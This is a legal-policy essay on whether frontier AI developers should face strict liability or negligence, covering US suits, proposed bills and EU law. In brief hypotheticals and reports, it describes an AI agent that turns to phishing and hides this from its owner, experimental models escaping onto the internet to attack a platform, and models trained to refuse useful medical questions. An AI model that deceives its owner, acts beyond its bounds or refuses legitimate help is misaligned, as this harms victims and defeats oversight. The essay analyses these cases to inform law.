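# Strict liability for frontier AI as a check on catastrophic risk and corporate power

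## How liability for accidents works, and how it applies to AI developers now

Strict liability for frontier AI would make the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models pay for the harm those models cause, whether or not the companies were careless. The proposal concerns tort law, which lets the victim of a civil wrong sue for money, as when a cyclist sues the driver who knocked her off her bicycle. Supporters think the rule would force developers to count the risk of a catastrophe as a cost of their own. Opponents prefer ordinary negligence law combined with regulation, and some would limit developers' liability.

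A single imagined case shows most of what divides them. A man with few computer skills uses a frontier model to break into several hospitals' networks and shut them down, and patients die. The attacker has no money, so the families sue the developer, the company that trained the model. What must the families prove to win?

### What the victims must prove

The default rule in American law is negligence, under which a defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is negligent, but a driver probably isn't negligent if the pedestrian jumped out from behind a van. If an AI system were involved in a fatal accident, the victims' families would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and that this failure caused the deaths.

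All of this is hard to prove. The families are strangers to the company and never used its model, so the company may deny that it owed them a duty of care. To prove carelessness, they must identify something the company should have done, such as run a test it skipped or close an account, and the evidence is on the company's servers. The company will also dispute causation, arguing that the attacker could have managed with a search engine instead and that his crime, not its model, was the legal cause of the deaths. American courts do not clear a defendant merely because someone else's crime led to the harm, and much depends on whether that crime was foreseeable.

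Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. The owner of a pet tiger, for example, must pay for injuries from a bite however secure the cage was. American courts apply this rule to blasting and a few other "abnormally dangerous" activities, and some scholars would extend that category to frontier AI. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model caused their harm.

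Products liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, sits between the two. If the handle comes off a new kettle and the water scalds the buyer, the manufacturer pays. The defect can be a manufacturing error, a flawed design or a missing warning. Lawyers call this liability strict, but a plaintiff who challenges a design often has to show that a safer one was feasible, which is close to showing that the manufacturer was careless. The doctrine covers tangible products, not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains in arguing that California should extend it to social media. The families would first have to persuade a court that a model running on the developer's computers is a product.

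Plaintiffs who win receive compensatory damages, which cover losses such as the scalded buyer's hospital bill and lost wages. A court can add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss, to punish or deter. A kettle maker that knew about the handles and kept selling the kettles might have to pay punitive damages.

### The economic idea

Economists analyse the same rules in terms of externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing, or bees that pollinate the orchard next door. Accident risk is often an external cost. The hospital patients were not part of any deal between the developer and its customers, and without liability the developer's only financial reason to consider their deaths is the damage to its reputation.

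The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard model in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm in dollars if the accident happens. More care makes an accident less likely, so p(x) falls as x rises. The expected harm is p(x)h, and the total cost to society is x + p(x)h. The best level of care minimizes this total. At that level, one more dollar spent on care would prevent one dollar of expected harm, so −p′(x)h = 1.

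Suppose that h is $100 million and that the company can choose among four levels of care.

| Care, x ($ million) | Probability of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)h ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6% | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 3% | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The total cost to society, x + p(x)h, is lowest when the company spends $2 million on care. A company that never pays for accidents spends nothing, but under strict liability it bears that whole cost, so it spends the $2 million. A court doesn't have to work out the right level of care, because the company does so itself.

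Negligence can also lead a company to take the same level of care. If courts set reasonable care at $2 million, a company that meets the standard pays only that amount, while one that spends less faces a total cost of $7 million or $10 million, so the company will meet the standard. But the remaining $3 million of expected harm then falls on the victims rather than the company.

That remainder matters because companies choose an activity level as well as a care level. A motorist's care level is how slowly she drives, and her activity level is how many miles she drives. A developer's care level is how much it invests in testing and safeguards, and its activity level is how many powerful models it trains, if any. Suppose the project in the table would earn the company $4 million before it pays for care or accidents. Under strict liability, the project costs the company $5 million, so the company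 drops it. Under negligence, it costs the company $2 million, so the company goes ahead, although society loses $1 million overall. Courts rarely correct this, because in negligence cases they examine how a defendant drove but seldom consider whether the trip was worth making.

The result depends on three assumptions that are doubtful for frontier AI. The company must be able to pay h, which it cannot do if the harm exceeds its assets. Victims must be able to trace the harm to the model and prove the link in court. And the project must not bring large benefits to outsiders who don't pay the company for them. If the project in the example were also worth $2 million to such outsiders, dropping it would be a mistake.

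### What American courts have decided

Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the common law of torts, which judges develop case by case, will largely govern frontier AI until legislatures do more. Courts have only begun to apply it to AI, and most early suits concern suicides, not attacks on strangers.

The best-known ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk with invented personalities, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. On 21 May 2025 a federal district court in Florida let most of her claims go forward. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app itself rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output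 was protected speech.

Lawyers read the ruling differently. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites it as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, while *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, describes the product question as still open. The judge's distinction partly explains the disagreement. The ruling is also a weak precedent, and other courts are free to disagree with it. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the parties settled before anyone tested them.

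Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas could matter a good deal to the hospital families. A missing age check is a feature of an app, but working instructions for breaking into a network look more like an idea, and American courts have long kept ideas out of products liability. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a products claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. The families would do better to argue that the model's safeguards were defective than that its answers were, though no court has confirmed that this would work.

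Raine v. OpenAI is the leading case against a frontier developer. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, caused their teenage son's suicide. They plead strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. OpenAI answered that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his death, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*.

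In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law Project's summary, *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026.

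The suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 are closer to the hospital case, because the plaintiffs are victims of a crime that someone else committed. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI's replies address the elements of the claim almost one by one. It argued in a filing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

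A parallel dispute in California is only about whether OpenAI had a duty to act. Psychotherapists there must act when a patient makes a credible threat of violence. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that courts should not hold it to the same standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

Harm to a third person also changes what the plaintiffs must prove about the model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and the two estates sued separately. OpenAI sought to have the federal suit dismissed as a duplicate of the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death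 is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. The ruling was procedural, but the same distinction applies to any victim who never used the model.

Some dangerous conduct may not involve a product under any definition. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI because experimental versions of its models had reached the public internet the previous July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous technology without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt reported in *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that all the major laboratories face. Nobody had bought or downloaded those experimental versions. Ramakrishnan lists such internal use of models among the limits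 on the scope of products liability, along with the open release of a model's code and parameters.

Negligence has no such threshold, so plaintiffs who lose the argument over products can still try to prove carelessness. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog notes.

### What American legislatures have done

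No American statute settles what a developer owes the victims of a catastrophe. In California, since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). The plaintiff must still prove everything else. California and a few other states have also passed safety laws that require frontier developers to publish information and report incidents. The most a company can owe under these laws is between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Those penalties go to the state rather than to victims, and they don't limit what an injured person can claim in tort.

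The fullest proposal in Congress is the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. The grounds for suing developers would be defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and "strict liability", according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the last ground as covering unreasonably dangerous defects present when the developer deploys the system, so even under strict liability a plaintiff would have to show a defect. Deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, would be liable mainly for unauthorised modification or intentional misuse. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee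 the day it was introduced, as *S. 2937* (2025) records, and Congress has not enacted it. If that hasn't changed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The House draft of 7 October 2026 is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and that it addresses harm caused by the developers' agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The hospital families are such third parties. Trahan released the act as a discussion draft, not as a bill before the House. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande,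 2026).

Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, behind a bill that would fit the hospital attack even more closely. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, MeriTalk reported in *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. "Reasonable safeguards" is the language of negligence, although the sponsors talk of making companies liable for any damage.

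The fate of these texts depends on the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and are preparing AI legislation that may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes relayed in *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The report didn't name any bills. Other legislators want to shield developers from lawsuits instead.

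### The European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines "product" to include software, while American courts are still arguing over whether software counts as one. The directive's preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

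An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may take into account a system's ability to keep learning after release. The directive also helps claimants when the company holds the evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the maker's liability, which would help the hospital families.

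Two features would help the developer. First, it escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence could matter a great deal for models that fail in ways their makers did not expect, although member states may remove it in some circumstances. Second, the preamble excludes information as such from the meaning of "product", so a European court could face much the same argument about ideas and expressions as in Garcia.

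The directive compensates only natural persons, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of data not used for professional purposes, so the hospitals could not use it to recover their own losses. The European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. It would have helped with such claims by making negligence suits over AI easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed, in certain cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally did so later that year. A European hospital that wants to sue a developer for negligence must therefore rely on national law, including that country's rules of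 proof.

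## The case for strict liability on frontier developers

According to Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Two other legal scholars and an advocacy group want to add strict liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance, argued for it in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and extended the argument in a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) compares AI with nuclear energy, whose creators also admitted they did not fully understand how much harm it could do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published a model bill in July 2026 for any state to adopt.

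Their proposals differ. Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's notice of his Harvard talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Henson would also require insurance but would cap a company's liability. The institute's bill covers only catastrophes.

### Why charge a careful developer?

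Weil (2025) argues in *The case for AI liability* that companies will spend too little on protecting strangers unless the law makes them pay for strangers' injuries. Dissatisfied customers can take their business elsewhere, but the patients in the hospital attack never chose the risk and cannot pressure the developer that way.

Economists often recommend a tax for problems of this kind, and Weil agrees that a tax suits carbon dioxide, since each ton adds a roughly known amount to climate risk but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability suits AI better, because nobody can say in advance how much risk a laboratory's decisions add, but investigators have a fair chance of tracing an actual accident to a particular model. Liability would not cover every harm, however. Weil accepts that no court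 would hold a developer liable if it published a model, its rivals learned from it, and the extra competition pushed another company into releasing something dangerous.

Weil also thinks liability suits a field in which experts disagree about the danger. A legislature that writes safety rules must estimate the risk before deciding how strict to be. Under a liability rule, it can leave that estimate to developers, because a developer that correctly judges its model safe will pay nothing. Weil concedes that an overconfident developer might press ahead anyway. This is one of his reasons for involving insurers, who would also have to be convinced that the model is safe.

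The argument so far supports some form of liability, but not necessarily strict liability. Under a negligence rule, careless developers also have to compensate the strangers they injure, so advocates of strict liability need a further reason to hold careful developers liable.

One reason supporters give for strict liability is that victims often can't see whether the developer was careful, and so can't prove that it wasn't (Future of Life Institute, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). Weil gives the example of an AI agent whose owner tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks, so the owner doesn't know and couldn't easily find out. To prove negligence, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have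 taken and that would have stopped the agent, and they may not be able to name one.

Weil helped to draft a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. The developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, so the bill would let a court presume that the agent had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved the same way. The developer could rebut this presumption.

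Strict liability solves only part of the proof problem, and it isn't the only remedy. Plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss can demand a company's internal documents. Some can make specific accusations even before that. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a single week. Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from a model's flagrant malfunction, which would help victims without abandoning the negligence standard. Under either rule, the hospital families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths.

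Negligence law has more difficulty with failures that nobody knew how to prevent. In his manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent, and that in such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase" because a court cannot name a precaution that the developer neglected. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* similarly argues that guardrails on a large language model are bound to be imperfect, and compares AI to nuclear waste, which is dangerous to handle whatever precautions people take.

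Weil also concludes that if courts only require established safety practices, a developer has little to gain by inventing new ones. The company in the earlier table spent $2 million on care and still faced a 3% chance of a $100 million accident. Suppose another $1 million of research would produce a safeguard that halves the risk. Expected harm would fall by $1.5 million, so the research is worth doing. Under strict liability, the company would come out $500,000 ahead, so it pays for the research. Under negligence, it already meets the standard and would owe nothing for the accident, so the research would cost it $1 million and save it nothing. It might even regret the discovery, because courts could start to expect everyone to use the new safeguard. This seems to be the best argument for strict liability.

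The last argument, about fairness, predates AI. In Powell v. Fall (1880), an English court heard a claim over a haystack burned by sparks from a steam traction engine. The court reasoned that if the engine was profitable, its owner could afford to pay for the damage, and if it wasn't, the public would be better off without it. The institute likewise emphasizes in its bill that a small number of companies profit from frontier AI while others bear the risk.

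Ramakrishnan cites Powell but disagrees with it. He argues that a company's earnings can be a poor measure of its product's value to society, and that liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market. Weil would rather reward such wider benefits openly, with grants, tax credits and prizes, than let developers leave victims to bear the cost of accidents.

### The decision to release a model

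Weil's argument about activity levels is the most disputed part of his case. He notes that courts judge how a motorist drove but seldom whether her trip was worth making, and that they wouldn't ask whether the driver of an SUV should have chosen a lighter car. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used well-established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have built a system with such abilities when so little was known about controlling it.

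Strict liability would also charge the developer for the risk that remains after it has used every such technique, making that risk a cost of releasing the model.

Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $150 million. Even after every known precaution, there is a 1% chance that the model causes a $20 billion disaster, which the company could afford to pay for. The expected harm is therefore $200 million. If courts look only at precautions, the company will release the model and keep the $150 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50 million by releasing the model, so it will hold the model back, offer it to fewer customers or look for a way to make it safer.

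Ramakrishnan replies that Weil has misdescribed negligence law. Releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can be described as careless releasing at least as naturally as too much releasing. Courts also sometimes find that a defendant should not have carried on an activity at all. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In Bolton v. Stone (1951), a ball hit out of a cricket ground struck a woman in the road. The club won because the risk was so small, but Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play it there at all.

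Judges keep some questions of this sort away from juries. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour slightly increases the danger to pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury decide whether the view was worth it, in part because people accept that kind of driving. He sees no comparable acceptance of companies that release AI systems knowing they might do serious harm in ways nobody can predict. Jurors would be told only to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told them it had been unable to prevent the harm but had released the model anyway would risk punitive damages. Ramakrishnan looked for a developer that had answered a claim about a model's dangerous behavior by arguing that the behavior was unpredictable, and found none. The developers facing such claims had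 each said they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is right that a court can find a company negligent for releasing a model at all, so "no purchase" is too strong. But the cases he cites also show how much a plaintiff would have to prove. The Pennsylvania rule concerns a drug that nobody should take, but a frontier model does useful work for millions of people. A jury would have to weigh all of that use against the disaster before finding the release negligent.

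If juries did this perfectly, the two rules would lead to the same releases. In the example above, a jury would find the release unreasonable because its expected harm of $200 million exceeded its benefit of $150 million, and a company that foresaw the verdict would hold the model back. Weil's argument therefore depends on courts being imperfect. Juries could easily misjudge whether a release was worthwhile, and under strict liability no court has to decide that question. Strict liability would also compensate victims when a justified release causes an accident, while negligence law leaves them with nothing.

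### Would a court call frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Judges could adopt strict liability without a statute. They would probably start with the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, which courts often follow. Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Courts weigh the factors together, so an activity doesn't have to satisfy all six.

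The first two factors are a high degree of risk and the likelihood that any resulting harm will be great. Advocates should easily establish the second, since the harms they have in mind include engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids. The degree of risk is more contestable. A court can judge blasting by its long record of accidents, but for an AI catastrophe it would have to rely on forecasts, and the forecasters disagree. Weil himself thinks courts should apply the label only if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI is that dangerous, and he accepts that doing so would extend existing law considerably.

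The third factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. This is the advocates' strongest argument, because no developer claims to know how to make a highly capable model completely safe. But in 1990 a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a leak from one of its rail shipments, reasoning that ordinary care could have prevented it. An AI developer could cite that case, but arguing that care would have prevented its own accident would bring it closer to admitting that it was careless.

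The fourth factor is whether the activity is uncommon, and the fifth is whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens. The fifth makes sense for blasting, which is safer in a desert than in a city, but a model that people can reach from anywhere has no single location to judge. Henson would drop both factors for AI. The sixth is whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. Developers have a strong answer to this, because people use their models for an enormous range of things. Advocates would therefore do better to argue about a single dangerous ability than about the whole model.

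Henson applied all six factors to a widely used tool that picked out patients for extra medical care and favored White patients over Black ones. She concluded that the tool might well qualify as abnormally dangerous. The tool did one narrow task, so it is not a good stand-in for a frontier model. If a tool like that is abnormally dangerous, a great deal of ordinary medical software could be too. Her result shows that the six factors are flexible, which gives a cautious judge reason to hesitate.

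The Third Restatement is less flexible, because under its section 20 (2010) an activity in common usage can never be abnormally dangerous. Its commentary treats the supply of electricity as common even where a single company provides it, because the wires run to nearly every building. The leading chatbots have a similarly wide reach, which weakens the argument advocates could make that only a handful of companies train frontier models. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will spread. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open-source models would match Anthropic's newest model at hacking within a year and a half.

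The exclusion of common activities may be unwise. Steven Shavell argued in 2018 that confining strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake, and his reasoning about activity levels applies to common activities as well as rare ones. A court that follows the Third Restatement would still have to apply the exclusion, unless it defined the activity narrowly. Few people would say that it is common to release a model that can design a new pathogen by itself. Ramakrishnan finds such lines hard to draw. Carrying out a long cyberattack without human help sounds abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, should count. The only real difference is how much harm each ability is likely to do and how good the reasons for releasing it are, and he thinks negligence law already handles that question better.

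The other main obstacle is that courts generally apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In Burkett v. Freedom Arms (1985), Oregon's supreme court rejected a strict liability claim against a gun maker because the danger has to come from the activity, not from someone's misuse of the product. The Third Restatement treats gun sales the same way. A developer sued over the hospital attack would argue that it, too, merely supplied something that a criminal misused.

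A gun maker loses control of the gun when it sells it, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers produces every answer itself, can see what users ask for and can cut them off, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI has argued in the Florida shooting suits that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument could hurt it here, since a company that performs a service can't easily claim to be a mere seller. Strict liability can also apply when someone else's crime causes the harm. In 1978 Alaska's supreme court held companies strictly liable for damage from explosives they had stored, which thieves had set off to hide a theft. The doctrine fits best when a developer's own experimental models do the damage, as in the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody has bought anything.

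### The Future of Life Institute's bill

A legislature can ignore these obstacles, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would. It declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity and makes developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes.

The bill defines harm as catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The first three can be totals over twelve months, and the totals for deaths and injuries combine the harm done by all of a developer's models, so the definition covers more than the word "catastrophic" suggests. If plaintiffs could trace a hundred suicides in one year to a single company's chatbots, that company would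 be strictly liable for all of them, even though each was a separate event.

The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The number is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill applies this threshold to the company, although the institute's summary describes it as a limit on the models covered. Once a developer has crossed the threshold, it is liable for any model it controls that can work across at least two kinds of intellectual task and is capable of catastrophic harm, including models trained with less computing power. A developer that has never crossed the threshold isn't covered, even if its model is capable of catastrophic harm.

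Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down forty hospitals and 130 patients die. Company A trained the model. Company B, which also trains frontier models, then improved the hacking skills of A's model for security work. The families don't have to prove that either company was careless or that the model was defective. Liability is joint and several, so they can collect the full amount from either company or divide it between them. If a court awards $10 million for each death, the families could collect the entire $1.3 billion from A. If B was responsible for 60% of the harm, A could then recover $780 million from B, but if B is bankrupt, A bears the loss.

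The bill bars both companies from arguing that the model acted on its own. Unlike California's present law, it also bars the defence that the model behaved unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It doesn't mention the defence that matters most in this case, that a person committed the crime. The bill applies to harm "caused by" a model but doesn't define the phrase for cases where a person used the model deliberately. A and B would therefore argue that the attacker was the legal cause of the deaths, and the families would again have to dispute whether his crime was foreseeable. This gap is odd because the institute's own example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon.

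Now suppose that the same man attacks one small hospital, and both companies behave exactly as they did in the first case. Four patients die and the repairs cost $15 million. The bill uses the federal definition of critical infrastructure and adds any asset whose disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. A state's main trauma center might meet that test, but this hospital probably wouldn't, in which case the Act doesn't apply and the families are left with negligence and products liability. A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would establish that the model is a product and the developer its manufacturer, but the families would still have to show a defect.

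The threshold makes the bill easier to defend as a rule for extraordinary dangers, but it excludes much of what Weil wants. He would use small accidents that could have been far worse to make developers pay for the larger risk. Under the bill, most of those accidents would stay under negligence law, because strict liability would begin only when the damages are large.

The bill's full text also does not ensure that developers could pay damages. It does not require them to buy insurance, hold a minimum of assets or post a bond. The only sum it sets is a civil penalty of up to $5 million per violation, which the state attorney general can seek. That penalty has no upper limit when the harm is to critical infrastructure. At $10 million per death, the largest developers could probably pay $1.3 billion to the families of 130 patients, but damages for an engineered virus that killed 100,000 people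 would come to $1 trillion.

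## The case for negligence law joined to regulation

Ramakrishnan wants courts to keep judging frontier developers by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and regulators to check on developers before anyone is hurt. He agrees with advocates of strict liability that developers should often pay for the harm their models cause. He disagrees with them first about misuse, because a general-purpose model can help a person do almost anything, including commit crimes.

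### People who misuse models

One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Another makes sending e-mail much more efficient, which lets a criminal infect many more computers with malicious software. In both cases, the model contributed to the victims' losses. A programming school doesn't have to pay for what its graduates steal, but a rule that made developers pay for every misuse would make them pay in both of these cases. He thinks virtually no court would accept that.

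An advocate of strict liability could reply that the thief, not the lesson, is the legal cause of the loss. But the man who attacked the hospitals also chose to commit a crime, so a limit on causation that protected the programming tutor could also protect the developer in the hospital case. To tell the two cases apart, a court would probably ask what the developer should have foreseen, as courts already do in negligence cases.

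The same difficulty arises when another organization changes a model. Suppose a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. The university may well owe damages. If the original developer also had to pay, even though it had no reason to distrust the university, it would hesitate to share its models with universities.

Ramakrishnan adds that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of the ways in which people will use or alter it, which makes the risk hard to insure. The maker of a self-driving car has far fewer uses and alterations to foresee. In 2012 California's supreme court refused to hold manufacturers of sound component parts liable for other companies' defective products, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against such unknowable risks.

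Negligence law also limits liability for misuse. American courts don't require car dealers to check that customers have driving licences, although some unlicensed buyers will foreseeably hurt people. Some in the AI industry would go much further and never hold the developer of an underlying model liable for misuse, a position Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Ramakrishnan thinks a family should have a real chance of winning if a user shows strong signs of distress and then kills himself with information from a chatbot, and the developer never installed readily available monitoring that would have noticed the distress. A court applying negligence law can let that family sue and still dismiss the claim against the programming tutor.

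### Answers that a developer would withhold

Strict liability could also do harm when nobody misuses the system. A medical chatbot that makes up a plainly false claim has malfunctioned, and Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the developer should pay without proof of carelessness. But even a good chatbot, like a good doctor, will sometimes suggest a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the developer had to pay for every death that resulted from such a diagnosis, it might stop the chatbot from answering medical questions, and patients it would have helped would lose out.

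The general objection is that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm its model does, while the developer collects only part of the benefit. Suppose parents ask a model a million questions a year about safe doses of a common painkiller. The answers are worth $5 million, mostly to children who get the right dose and pay the developer nothing. Under a flat subscription, the developer earns only $100,000 from the questions. Occasionally someone uses an answer to harm himself, and the expected harm is $1 million a year.

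Society is far better off if the model answers. Under strict liability, though, the developer loses $900,000 a year if the model answers, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefits would find answering reasonable, so the developer would keep its $100,000 and let the model answer. Developers already train models on examples of good responses and write principles for them to follow, so they can make a model more or less forthcoming about medicines.

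Liability can also affect which customers a developer wants. Some people who use a consumer chatbot will have serious mental illnesses, so Ramakrishnan expects it to attract more claims than an equally profitable service for businesses. A developer facing strict liability might therefore neglect consumers. Negligence reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

Steven Shavell's answer, in the 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, is to keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit outsiders. Weil agrees, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on AI subsidies. In his view, excusing developers from liability for some of their risks is also a subsidy, but a badly targeted one. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, raises a related worry that officials can subsidize activities they favor by applying a lenient negligence rule to them.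 In the painkiller example, the people harmed bear the losses from a service that benefits everyone else.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change which questions the developer answers. If the government gives the developer a $10 million grant, the developer still loses $900,000 a year by answering questions about painkillers, so it takes the grant and refuses the questions. The government would have to pay it specifically for answering them, and set similar payments for countless other kinds of request, from medical questions to computer code that a user might use against someone else. He doubts that Congress will create such a scheme, or that anyone has the expertise to run it.

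His argument is stronger than Weil's here. Weil's proposed subsidies can reward a company for working on medical AI, but they don't make it cheaper for the company to answer a risky question. Weil is right that negligence makes victims pay for other people's benefits, but that is an objection about fairness, and addressing it wouldn't lead companies to answer the painkiller questions.

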